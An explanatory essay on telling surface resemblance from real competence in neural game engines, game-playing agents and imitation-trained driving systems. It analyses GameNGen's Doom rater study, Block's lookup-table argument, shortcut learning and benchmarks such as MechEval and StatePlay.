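# Human-like competence or surface resemblance in learned game engines, game-playing agents and self-driving systems

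## What resemblance and competence mean for a game engine, a player and a driver

Neural networks now generate video games frame by frame, play games against people, and drive cars. Such a system can look convincing long before anyone knows whether it can do its job, and it can look odd even when it does the job well. Resemblance is how closely a system's output matches human behaviour or a real game, according to judges or statistical measures. Competence is the ability to succeed at a task across the conditions the task covers, including those unlike the training data.

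GameNGen is a neural network that produces the 1993 shooter *Doom* without running any of the game's code. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) showed people short clips of it next to clips of the real game, and the viewers did only slightly better than guessing at telling which was real. For driving, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) gives the hypothetical example of a network trained to copy human driving from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network matches the recorded braking very well because it relies on the light. When the network drives the car itself, no human brakes first, so the light stays dark and the car does not brake for a pedestrian.

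The clip passes the test of resemblance, but this doesn't show whether the network follows *Doom*'s rules when a player does something unusual. The self-driving system also passes, but only when it isn't controlling the car.

### Three questions

Much confusion about these systems comes from treating three questions as one: whether the output looks right, whether the system acts as a human would, and whether it succeeds at the task. Viewers comparing clips can judge only how the output looks. Comparing an agent's moves with a database of human games shows how human the moves are, but not whether the agent wins. Testing for success requires a result that can go wrong, such as a lost match, a crash, or a door the player opened that closes itself while out of view.

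Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related distinction for game-playing agents. Lin separates playstyle, the way an agent makes its decisions, from the rational decision-making that most AI research concentrates on.

A system can have either human-likeness or ability without the other. The standard example of ability without much human-likeness is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Plaat reports in the textbook *Learning to Play* (preface dated 2020) that commentators found AlphaGo's style refreshing and a few of its moves highly surprising.

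| | Succeeds at the task | Fails at the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts like a human** | The illustrative car, trained with the dashboard masked out: it brakes for the pedestrian | The same car, trained with the dashboard in view: it matches recorded braking and fails on the road |
| **Does not act like a human** | AlphaGo, which won with moves that surprised expert commentators | An untrained *Doom*-playing agent that picks its keys at random |

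The AlphaGo cell needs a caveat because most of the program's moves surprised nobody. Human professionals have also studied its games and used its ideas, so what counts as a human move has changed since 2016.

The table shows two ways to misjudge a system. An observer can see human-like behaviour and wrongly credit the system with ability (top right), or see strange behaviour and wrongly conclude that it lacks ability (bottom left). The first mistake gets more attention, probably because it leads to crashes, but an observer in 2016 who took AlphaGo's odd moves for blunders would have been just as wrong.

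### Four kinds of system

A learned game engine is a neural network that replaces hand-written game code, generating a game's next frame from the earlier frames and the player's inputs. It is a kind of world model, a learned model that predicts what an environment will do next, given an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) names GameGAN, which imitated *Pac-Man* and *Doom*, as an early example.

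A learned game engine imitates a program, so it makes no sense to ask whether the engine itself is human-like. People are involved only as judges who watch its output and players who control the game. The engine's task is to do what the original program would have done, and producing the right picture is only part of that. The survey shows how easily appearance and correct behavior can be confused. It describes GameNGen's pictures as indistinguishable from the real game by human evaluators, a somewhat stronger claim than the viewers' scores support, and then also credits the network with consistent enemies and correct ammunition counts.

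Game-playing agents and self-driving cars have human players and drivers to copy. Each uses a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, which here is a neural network. The action is a move or a key press for an agent, and steering, accelerating or braking for a car.

Simulated traffic is the fourth kind. To test a driving policy off the road, engineers need simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it, and learned models can supply their movements. Resemblance matters a great deal here, because a simulated driver that never hesitates or cuts in may drive very well but still poorly represent the people a real car will meet.

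### How the systems learn, and how people test them

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to map what the human saw to what the human did. The training does not specify the purpose of the action, so it teaches resemblance directly, and any competence has to come as a by-product of imitation.

Self-play, by contrast, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and reward. The other players or drivers are copies of the policy being trained, and the reward is for winning or reaching a destination. Self-play does not require human examples, so any human-likeness that results is a by-product.

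An open-loop test compares a policy's predicted actions with a recording, and the predictions don't affect what happens next. If the network would have steered into a ditch, the recording still shows the car on the road, and the next prediction starts from a safe position. In a closed-loop test, the system's own actions determine the situations it meets next, so steering into the ditch would put the car there. Learned game engines can be tested either way. An engineer can feed the network true frames from a real game and score the single frame it predicts, or feed the network its own output and examine the game after a few minutes.

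The gap between these tests comes largely from distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. De Haan and colleagues explain that imitation inherently produces this shift. The policy is trained on situations that resulted from a human's choices, but on the road it meets situations that result from its own. A small error puts the car in a situation the human never faced, where the recordings give no guidance and another error is more likely.

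Hidden state is the part of the truth that determines what happens next but is not visible in the current frame, such as an enemy behind a door. Valevski and colleagues set this out formally. In *Doom* the state is the contents of the program's memory, the observation is the pixels on the screen, and a rendering function turns the state into the observation, losing much of it on the way. The original program computes the next state from the full current state and the key press. A learned engine samples the next frame from

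$$q(o_n \mid o_{<n}, a_{\le n}),$$

where $o_{<n}$ stands for the earlier frames and $a_{\le n}$ for the key presses so far. Whatever the rendering left out, the network has to infer from those or get wrong. Players and drivers have the same difficulty with opponents' cards and with children behind parked vans.

### Turing's test and the giant table

The question of whether behaviour can prove ability is older than these systems. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing "Can machines think?" with a conversation test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes his prediction that an average interrogator would one day have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In a 1952 BBC discussion, Turing added that a jury should judge many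 times and sometimes get a real man, so that nobody could safely answer "machine" every time. He held that passing was enough to show intelligence, but not that failing showed its absence.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) thought that judges might reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or be fooled by a mindless one, as people were by Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. That program, about two hundred lines long, picked out key words and turned the user's sentences into questions, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

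Block's main objection does not depend on judges, so better ones would not have satisfied him. A person could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Suppose a very large team writes down all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what a certain Aunt Bertha would say, and a machine stores the list. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types out the next line. It would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed during the hour, but Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence behind its replies belongs to the people who wrote the list.

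Block also gives a simpler example that doesn't require an impossible library. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and passes each one's moves on to the other. His play is brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from it because all his moves come from the grandmasters.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The processing need not resemble ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent because they thought by quite different mechanisms. He claims only that some mechanisms, such as looking up the answer, disqualify behaviour from counting as intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes even this and argues that the fault lies in the lookup machine's linguistic behaviour rather than in its inner process.

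An obvious objection to Block's machine is that its lookup table would be too large to build. Block roughly estimates $10^{1500}$ conversations for a one-hour test, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That seems right as an answer to that claim, and Shieber grants it. But it doesn't settle whether a particular network on a particular computer could be a lookup table.

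Shieber's reply has two parts, and the first concerns sampling. Say that a system has a general capacity if it answers correctly on more than half of all possible inputs. Draw $k$ inputs at random from the whole space and demand that it get more than three quarters of them right. The chance that a system without the capacity slips through is then at most

$$e^{-k/16},$$

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 samples and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. This is weaker than a logical proof, though at 1,000 samples the difference is hard to care about.

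*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long a conversation a machine could sustain from memorized conversations alone. It estimates that speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second, so the number of conversations to store doubles more than 16 times with each further second. A memory the size of the universe, packed at a density that Shieber calls a gross overestimate, could hold every possible conversation up to about 37 seconds long. Allowing for the time signals need to cross the memory reduces this to 27 seconds. A universe ten times larger would add less than a second to the 37-second limit.

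So no system passes a long, open-ended test by pure lookup. This argument depends on the test being long and is weakest for tests that last a few seconds, as comparisons of game clips often do. It also doesn't rule out a hybrid that Block had already described, which combines a modest store of prepared conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's and might do as well as most people. A trained network that has memorised some things and learned rules of thumb for others looks much more like this hybrid than like a lookup table.

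### Shortcuts

The sampling bound holds only if the test cases are drawn at random from the whole task, which is rarely how learned systems are tested. Researchers usually train a system on some of their recordings and test it on the rest. Success on that test is evidence about how the system would do on more recordings of the same kind.

Shortcut learning can go undetected here. A network takes a shortcut when it relies on a cue, such as the dashboard light, that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes how a hazard on the road causes the human to brake, which turns on the light, so the light and the braking go together in the data. They also go together in the held-out recordings, so testing on more of these recordings cannot expose the network's reliance on the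 light.

Learned game engines can take shortcuts that reverse cause and effect. If a player of GameNGen keeps shooting at nothing, an enemy may appear, because players in the training data usually shot when an enemy was there. Ordinary data would not reveal this mistake.

A network that has learned a shortcut, unlike one that has memorised answers, still generalises to new roads and corridors as long as the cue relates to the answer as it did in training. This makes shortcuts harder to spot than memorisation, and they are the more likely problem for game engines and cars.

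### When a strange mistake is only a strange mistake

It is also possible to give a system too little credit. Since Noam Chomsky's 1965 work in linguistics, cognitive scientists have distinguished competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the usual definitions: competence is the internal knowledge underlying a capacity, and performance is the observable behaviour of a system that exercises it. On Chomsky's view, people's mechanisms for understanding language can handle sentences of any length, but distraction, boredom and limited memory prevent this in practice. A listener can therefore get lost in a two-hundred-word sentence and still know English grammar.

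The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. Learning systems approach human accuracy in many domains but also fail in ways no person would. These failures may reflect a deep difference in underlying capacity or may be superficial, and we can't tell which from how strange the mistake is. For example, a game-playing agent that walks straight past a distant enemy looks stupid, but it may have missed the enemy because the screen images it receives were shrunk to too few pixels.

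A comparison can also be unfair because it overestimates humans, a mistake that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against. Human drivers sometimes brake late and human players sometimes forget which doors they opened, so a fair test compares a machine with what people actually do under the same conditions.

Anyone can misuse this distinction to defend a favourite system by calling each failure superficial. That explanation is credible only if it leads to a testable prediction. For example, if a mistake is blamed on a reduced image, it should disappear when the agent is given the full-size one. If the mistake remains, the reduced image was not the cause.

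Chomsky used "competence" to mean a speaker's knowledge of their language. Here it means that a game engine, agent or car succeeds across the conditions of its task. The working test is whether it still succeeds after changes that leave the task the same.

Reinforcement-learning researchers already make changes of this sort. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, list benchmarks that alter a game's starting conditions or visual appearance but keep its rules and objectives the same. They explain that such changes matter even for very strong players because superhuman results in Atari games, Go and *StarCraft* typically reflect extensive optimisation within fixed environments. The equivalent test for a learned engine is to open a door, walk away, wait, and come back. For a driver, it might be an unfamiliar town with the same traffic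 law.

Deciding which changes leave the task the same is partly a matter of judgement. Repainting a Go board doesn't affect the game, but a new rule of capture makes it a different game. A program that loses under the new rule has failed to learn the new game, an ability Ying and colleagues would also like to test, but the loss doesn't show that it was bad at the old one. Taping over the brake light on the dashboard clearly leaves the driving task the same, because it doesn't change when a car should stop, but the network that relied on the light loses its only cue to brake.

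## How GameNGen reproduces Doom and how people judged it

When a learned engine copies an existing game, every frame has a right answer, because the original program determines what each key press should do. Valevski and colleagues, who all worked at Google at the time, released GameNGen in August 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They presented it as the first fully neural game engine that people could play in real time, at high quality and for minutes on end, in a game as complex as *Doom*. Later systems do much more, but GameNGen is still worth examining because the team tested it on human judges and listed its faults.

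### Recording an agent at play

GameNGen was meant for human players, so the ideal training data would have been recordings of people playing *Doom*. Valevski and colleagues couldn't collect enough of those, so they trained an agent to play the game and recorded its play.

The agent used reinforcement learning to learn to play in ViZDoom, a version of the game for researchers. It received a shrunken screen image and map, each 160 by 120 pixels, along with its last 32 actions. It gained 1,000 points for killing an enemy, 300 for hitting one, 500 for finding a secret and 100 for picking up an item or weapon. It lost 100 points when it took a hit and 5,000 when it died. It also gained points for entering new areas, with more for distant ones.

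The agent was meant to produce recordings that resembled human play, or at least covered many different situations, rather than to score highly. The researchers therefore kept everything, from its first random key presses to its best games. To imitate the smoothness of human play, they also held each action for four frames and made the agent more likely to repeat its last action. They trained the game engine on a random subset of 70 million examples from these recordings, and it never had access to *Doom*'s code or memory.

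### Learning the next frame

Valevski and colleagues built GameNGen by adapting Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator that turns a written description into a picture. Diffusion models like this one are trained to recover pictures that have been mixed with random noise, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture in several steps. For GameNGen, the team replaced the written description with the player's last 64 key presses and added the previous 64 frames, so that each new picture had to fit what the player had just seen and done.

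Stable Diffusion works on compressed pictures. An encoder, written $\phi$, turns each 8-by-8 patch of pixels into four numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers back into pixels at the end. For one training example, take a recorded stretch of play $T$ that ends in frame $o_n$. Compress that frame to get $x_0$, draw random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

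The number $t$, drawn at random between 0 and 1, sets how much noise goes in, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the picture that survives. The network has to predict a particular combination of noise and picture, known as the velocity:

$$v=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 .$$

This is a roundabout way of asking for the picture, since $x_0=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,v$. Training minimises the average squared error of the prediction,

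$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon,T}\left[\left\lVert v-v_\theta\big(x_t,\,t,\,\{\phi(o_i)\}_{i<n},\,\{A(a_i)\}_{i<n}\big)\right\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $A$ turns each key press $a_i$ into a vector. In words: given the true earlier frames, the key presses and a noisy version of the next frame, work out what the next frame was.

The loss has no term for health, ammunition, doors or monsters. It rises only when the predicted picture is wrong, so the network learns a rule of *Doom* only as far as the rule helps it predict the next picture.

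Training the network on true earlier frames leads to distribution shift during play, because the network then works from frames it generated itself, including their errors. In a test where the player stood still, the picture deteriorated quickly after 20 to 30 frames, or little more than a second.

To fix this, Valevski and colleagues added random noise to the earlier frames in the training data. They varied the amount from example to example and gave it to the network as an input. Copying the earlier frames exactly no longer worked, so the network learned to correct them. The player could then stand still without the picture decaying. When the researchers later edited a starting frame by hand, the network ignored small local changes, which they attributed to the noise training. The same tendency might remove a small detail that matters to the game, such as a distant enemy.

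Image generators usually need dozens of denoising steps to make a good picture, but GameNGen uses four. Each step takes 10 milliseconds on a single Google TPU chip, and decoding takes another 10, so a frame takes 50 milliseconds and the game runs at 20 frames a second. Using 64 steps did not make the frames more accurate. The researchers suggest that four steps are enough partly because the previous frames determine most of what the next one will look like.

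The standard decoder garbled small details, particularly the digits in the bar at the bottom of the screen that shows health and ammunition, so the researchers also retrained the decoder alone against frames from the real game. This made the digits clearer to players but did not affect what happened next in the game, because the compressed frames are fed back into the network, not the decoded pixels.

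### What the image measures say

The simplest test gave the network true past frames, let it predict a single frame, and compared the result with the frame the game had produced. Valevski and colleagues did this for 2,048 held-out trajectories from five levels. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. GameNGen scored 29.4, which works out at a typical error of about 9 brightness levels and is similar to a JPEG image saved at a quality setting of 20 to 30. The researchers also report an LPIPS of 0.249. LPIPS compares two pictures by the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them, which follows human judgments of similarity better than raw pixels do, and lower is better.

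These are open-loop results, and PSNR falls once the model runs on its own output. On recordings of human play, it fell from 25.06 for the first generated frame to 19.02 after three seconds, which means the typical pixel error doubled.

According to Valevski and colleagues, most of the divergence comes from small differences in movement speed that add up. If the simulated player walks slightly faster than the real one, after a second or two both are looking down the same corridor from different spots. Every edge then falls on different pixels, and all of this lowers PSNR, although someone playing the game might see nothing wrong. The falling score is therefore not enough to conclude that the simulation has collapsed, because a competent simulation need not match the original game exactly.

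PSNR can also overrate a frame. An enemy 10 pixels wide and 20 tall covers about a quarter of 1% of a 320-by-240 frame, so leaving it out lowers the score only slightly, even though its absence greatly changes the game.

Fréchet video distance (FVD) avoids the problem of drifting viewpoints because it doesn't pair frames. It extracts features from a set of simulated clips and a set of real ones, then measures the distance between the two distributions. GameNGen scored 114 for 16-frame clips and 186 for 32-frame clips, where lower is better. The scale has no natural unit, so the scores are hard to interpret without another engine's results on the same clips. And since FVD never compares a simulated clip with its real counterpart, an engine that ignored the player's keys could in principle score well if its videos looked like typical *Doom*.

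When trained on 1 million examples instead of 70 million, the network drew unfamiliar viewpoints well but was poor at consistency and game logic, and players could not kill monsters. With 10 million, detail and consistency improved. These findings come from watching recorded play rather than measuring a success rate, but they suggest that a network can learn to draw *Doom* convincingly before it learns the game's rules.

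### Reading the rater study

Ten people watched short clips of the simulation side by side with the real game and had to pick the real one. There were 130 clips, lasting 1.6 or 3.2 seconds. The raters chose correctly 58% of the time with the shorter clips and 60% with the longer ones. To check whether errors build up during a long session, Valevski and colleagues prepared 150 more comparisons, with 3-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play. The raters were right 50% of the time on these.

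In a two-choice test, a rater with closed eyes scores 50%, so 60% correct does not mean that people recognised the game in 60% of the pairs. If they recognised it in a fraction $g$ of the pairs and guessed in the rest, the proportion correct is

$$p=g+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-g).$$

A score of 60% then gives $g=0.20$, and 58% gives 0.16. Other explanations fit these scores equally well. Ten raters would also average 60% if two never made a mistake and eight guessed, or if all ten found every pair very slightly different. An engine with a glaring fault in one clip out of five can therefore get the same average as one with a faint blemish everywhere, although the two need different repairs.

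Psychologists often convert percentages like these into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose that every clip leaves a rater with some impression of how real it is, that these impressions vary along a bell curve, and that the curve for the real game sits d′ standard deviations above the curve for the simulation. The rater picks the clip with the stronger impression. The difference between two such impressions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

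$$d'=\sqrt{2}\,Z(p),$$

where $Z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. (When people judge items one at a time, d′ is instead $Z$ of the hit rate minus $Z$ of the false-alarm rate, the form used in *A dual role of prestimulus spontaneous neural activity in visual object recognition*.) For 58%, $Z$ is 0.202 and d′ is about 0.29. For 60%, $Z$ is 0.253 and d′ is about 0.36. At 50%, d′ is zero. As a check on the scale, the same conversion turns 71% correct into 0.78, the value that appears in a meta-analysis of hearing tests, *The Association Between the Processing of Binaural Temporal-Fine-Structure Information and Audiometric Threshold*. The raters' two bell curves therefore overlapped almost entirely, and "only slightly better than random chance", the researchers' own description, is fair for the short clips.

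The 50% figure is imprecise because it comes from 150 judgments. If $n$ judgments are independent, the standard error of a proportion $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 4.1 percentage points here. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 42% to 58%. Raters scored 58% on the 1.6-second clips, so the result is compatible with raters being as good at spotting GameNGen after ten minutes of play as they were in the first study.

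All of this depends on how many judgments each percentage is based on, and Valevski and colleagues do not say whether one rater or all ten judged each pair. The table shows both cases, assuming that the 130 clips were split equally between the two lengths and that all judgments were independent.

| Clips | Real game identified | d′ | 95% interval, one rater per pair | 95% interval, ten raters per pair |
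|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 seconds | 58% | 0.29 | 46% to 70% | 54% to 62% |
| 3.2 seconds | 60% | 0.36 | 48% to 72% | 56% to 64% |
| 3 seconds, after 5 to 10 minutes of play | 50% | 0 | 42% to 58% | 47% to 53% |

With one rater per pair, neither short-clip result on its own shows that people could tell the difference at all, but with ten raters per pair, both do. The intervals for ten raters are too narrow, however, because ten judgments of the same pair are not independent. If a clip contains a visible glitch, several people will probably notice it. Judgments by the same person also tend to be correlated, since some people are better at this than others.

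The score also fell from 60% to 50%, which is odd because accumulating errors should make later clips easier to identify. The drop may be due to chance, or the later clips may have shown less revealing moments, but GameNGen is unlikely to have become more realistic as it ran.

Even a score of exactly 50% would not prove that the simulation and the game look the same, because a study can fail to detect a difference that exists. To show that they are equivalent, a researcher has to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough judgments to rule out anything larger. If anything between 45% and 55% counts as equivalent and raters score exactly 50%, it would take about 385 independent judgments to fit the whole 95% interval inside those limits, so 150 are not enough. In practice it would take more than 385, since few studies land exactly in the middle.

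### What a three-second clip leaves out

People watched three-second clips that began after five minutes of generation. The paper's abstract reports near-chance performance "even after 5 minutes of auto-regressive generation", which could be misread as the viewing time.

Having people judge short clips is a reasonable test of whether the picture decays, which was the main worry about engines of this kind, and GameNGen did well on it. It can't test whether the game keeps track of what happened earlier. A 3.2-second clip at 20 frames a second contains 64 frames, the same number the network receives as its history, so no rater saw a clip longer than that history. If a monster killed four minutes earlier had come back to life, raters couldn't have told from the clip that anything was wrong.

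The raters also had no controls, so they couldn't turn round to check a door or fire at a wall to see whether the ammunition count dropped, as a player could. Their scores of 58% and 60% are below the 70% that Turing expected from an average interrogator, but his interrogator could ask any question for five minutes.

Valevski and colleagues report that they could often identify the real game after a few seconds of play because they knew the simulation's limitations. They give no count, so this is an anecdote, but I see no reason to doubt it, since the admission goes against their own interest. It means that the differences were detectable. A rater unfamiliar with *Doom* might notice that two clips differ but have no idea which is the original, and would then score about 50% by guessing, despite being able to tell the clips apart.

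Results from a later system suggest that longer clips help raters only somewhat. Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralOS*, trained a network to imitate a computer desktop and showed raters 10 to 60 seconds of its output next to a recording of the real desktop responding to the same user. Raters did only slightly better than chance at identifying the real desktop on clips of up to 20 seconds. Yet when the screen should have changed substantially, as when an application opens, the network produced the recorded change only 37.7% of the time. This figure is too harsh because some changes counted as wrong were legitimate but came a little early or late. Still, the problem was not apparent from the raters' scores.

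Raters can also identify a simulation for trivial reasons. The disk-space counter on the NeuralOS desktop flickered, so Rivard and colleagues repeated the comparison with the bottom 40 pixels cut off. A viewer can recognize the simulation by the flicker without learning anything about whether its applications open properly.

### Where the simulation goes wrong

GameNGen receives a little over three seconds of history, yet much of the game stayed consistent when people played it for minutes. A good part of this consistency comes from the bar at the bottom of the screen, which shows the player's ammunition, health and available weapons. If the bar shows 37 rounds and the player fires once, the network can draw 36 in the next frame from the count in the previous frame. The player's location isn't written on the screen, but the network can infer it from the view.

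Enemies in another room leave no such record. Valevski and colleagues think the network uses the ammunition and health totals to infer whether those enemies are dead, since a player who has fought there will usually have less of both. This should generally work in ordinary play, but a player who emptied the gun into a wall could presumably walk into the next room and find its enemies gone.

The researchers say it is easy to create situations in which three seconds of history are not enough. In shorter training runs, increasing the history from 1 past frame to 4 raised PSNR from 20.94 to 22.26, but increasing it from 4 to 64 added only 0.10. They conclude that a longer memory would probably need a different design or training method. The small gain may also be due to averaging PSNR across frames, because older frames matter when a player returns to a place such as a door, and most frames don't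 involve a return.

Later systems remember for longer. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a Google DeepMind model that generates many different worlds from written descriptions, lets users change the weather or add characters by typing, and has a visual memory of about a minute. The model's successor, Genie 4, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes and adds sound, according to The Indian Express article *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*.

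GameNGen can make an enemy appear when the player keeps shooting, because it learned to associate the two from its training recordings. More memory would not fix this. Rivard and colleagues found a similar fault in NeuralOS: when they trained it only on demonstrations by an AI agent, moving the cursor towards a window's close button closed the window without a click. They added random mouse and keyboard input to break the association, and the final data had 120,000 random demonstrations and 2,000 by the agent. GameNGen's data also included some random play, from the agent's earliest training, but apparently not enough to break the association between shooting and enemies.

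GameNGen also behaves wrongly in parts of *Doom* that the recorded agent never explored. Even at the end of training, the agent had not visited every location or tried every interaction. Near the starting position, a network trained on purely random play was almost as accurate after three seconds as one trained on the agent's play, with a PSNR of 20.20 against 20.94. At a medium distance, which random play seldom reaches, the gap widened to 16.50 against 20.21. Whether the network failed to learn a rule or never had an example of it makes no difference to a player, but it matters to an engineer because better exploration might fill gaps in the recordings but would not extend the network's three-second memory.

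GameNGen does more than replay its recordings. In a preliminary experiment, Valevski and colleagues trained a version with random starting positions, pasted monsters into frames from areas where they never appeared in the training data, and let the network continue from there. The monsters often fitted into their new surroundings, moved about, shot at the player and caused damage. These are selected examples without a success rate, but a network that could only repeat familiar scenes could not have produced working enemies in areas where it had never seen them.

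## Testing generated games for rules, hidden state and memory

The pasted monsters suggest that GameNGen learned some of *Doom*'s rules, but a few chosen examples can't show how many it learned or how reliably it follows them. To find out, researchers have to decide what the engine should get right and then count its failures.

Tests of a generated game can target its appearance, mechanics or persistence. Appearance is whether the picture looks like the game. Mechanics are the rules for how an action or contact changes part of the game, such as a hit lowering health, and the test is whether the generated game gets them right. Persistence means that changes last, so a fighter who has lost stays down, and a wall the player built is still there after the player walks round the lake.

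An engine can do well on appearance, mechanics or persistence and still fail on the others. World Labs (2026), in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, points out that people use the term "world model" both for a video model that draws beautiful but physically impossible flames and for a physics engine that simulates combustion accurately. The frame-quality measures and short clips used to evaluate GameNGen mostly test appearance. Tests of mechanics and persistence range from predicting a single frame to letting someone play freely, and those closer to free play give an engine many more ways to fail.

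### Scoring only what changes

Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, built a test called MechEval on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Each game is a program that displays a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. A network predicts the next frame from the recent frames and actions.

Copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of the cells right, because only about 50 of the 4,096 cells change from one move to the next. Those cells show the effects of the rules. A network that had learned none of the rules could therefore score within 1.2 points of one that had learned all of them.

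To avoid this, the researchers added code to the games that records which mechanics operate at each step and which cells each one changes. If $C$ is the set of cells that a mechanic changes at a given step, the accuracy of a prediction is

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of cells } c \text{ in } C \text{ for which } p_c=r_c}{\text{number of cells in } C},$$

where $p_c$ is the colour that the network predicts for cell $c$ and $r_c$ is the cell's real colour in the next frame. Copying the previous frame now scores zero, since every cell in the set has changed colour.

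The games are new to the network, so Onoda and colleagues also measure how quickly it learns. Each occurrence of a mechanic counts as one exposure. "Exposures to criterion" is the number of exposures before accuracy reaches 80% and stays at or above it. Suppose a network scores 20% the first time a tile rotates a piece, then 85%, 60%, 82% and 90% on the next four occurrences. Its exposures to criterion is three, because its accuracy stays above 80% only from the fourth occurrence onward.

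Every network follows the same 279 recordings of human play, so none can benefit from exploring better. The games change, and 20 of them contain 69 mechanics in total. Any earlier training comes from other games. A network fails if it gets the colour wrong in a cell that the mechanic changed. The researchers' main network, WARC, adjusts its weights after every move.

| Method | Accuracy on changed cells | Mechanics that reached the 80% criterion |
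|---|---|---|
| WARC, learning during play | 69.1% | 81% |
| WARC, learning during play but with no earlier training | 35.0% | 49% |
| Looking up earlier moves | 32.9% | 23% |
| DreamerV3, an earlier world model, learning during play | 25.9% | 9% |
| WARC, with no learning during play | 18.4% | 14% |

The lookup method is a small, working program similar to Block's machine. It stores every move so far and predicts each cell from what happened the last time the same 3-by-3 patch occurred with the same action. It predicts a third of the changed cells correctly without any general rule, so a network has to beat that score before anyone credits it with learning the mechanics.

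WARC does much better, but it might also have memorised what it saw. To check, Onoda and colleagues let it learn from one recording, stopped the learning, and tested it on other recordings of the same game. For actions in places the first recording had not shown, accuracy rose to about 80% for key presses and 70% for mouse clicks after 10 to 19 exposures. Accuracy for clicks on the next level reached only about 40%. WARC had learned something more general than a list of moves, but some of what it learned was specific to the level.

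WARC also generalised too far. After learning that a key moves an object, it predicted that the object would move even through a wall. The accuracy formula doesn't count this mistake because it scores only cells that should change, and a blocked move leaves the object's cells unchanged. Onoda and colleagues therefore also report how many unchanged cells a network wrongly alters. WARC altered 0.11% of them, or 4 to 5 cells per frame, and DreamerV3 altered 3.07%, or about 124.

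MechEval is an open-loop test, because the network is given the true frame after each prediction. The grid also shows nearly everything that matters, so hidden state is almost untested. But the same scoring would work for any game whose program can record its own changes. In *Doom*, an evaluator could score just the ammunition digits after a shot, or the patch of floor where a monster fell.

### A fighter with no health left

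A playable engine has to continue from its own output. *StatePlay* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested engines on five-second clips of the fighting game *Street Fighter 3*. Each engine continued from a given frame, following a set series of button presses. The clips varied in what the rules required: a win, a loss, a special attack that should work because the player's skill meter is full, a special attack that should fail because the meter isn't full, or ordinary fighting. An engine failed if, for example, the wrong fighter won.

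ReactiveGWM, the strongest existing engine in the comparison, made obvious mistakes. In one clip the opponent's health runs out, but he stays on his feet and keeps attacking. In another the player's health reaches zero, but the player celebrates while the opponent lies on the ground. A longer memory would not have helped, because a fighting game shows both health bars throughout.

Lin and colleagues' own engine, StatePlay, predicts numbers as well as pictures. While recording gameplay, they read five values from the game's memory: the timer, both fighters' health and both skill meters. They added a small branch to the network to predict how these values change. This branch exchanges information with the one that draws the picture. The network had to learn the rule that zero health ends the round from 10,000 clips, of which 2,000 ended in a win or a loss.

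After both engines were trained on these clips, an AI judge found the mechanics correct in 82.3% of StatePlay's clips and 63.7% of ReactiveGWM's. Their pictures were almost equally close to the real game, with StatePlay scoring 0.378 and ReactiveGWM 0.376 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical pictures score 1. ReactiveGWM followed the controls slightly better, performing the commanded attack every time, compared with 95% of the time for StatePlay. An evaluator who checked only the pictures and the controls might well have preferred ReactiveGWM, although it broke the rules more often.

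When the researchers put pictures and numbers through one shared network instead of two linked branches, the model still predicted the numbers, but its mechanics score was 64.7%, hardly better than ReactiveGWM's. All of these results come from one game and 100 test clips, so they are better evidence that the failure exists than of how common it is in other games.

### The same picture with a different hidden fact

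Suppose a locked chest should open only if the player has the key, but the screen looks the same whether or not the player has it. An engine that always opens the chest will be right whenever the player has the key, and no single clip will look wrong.

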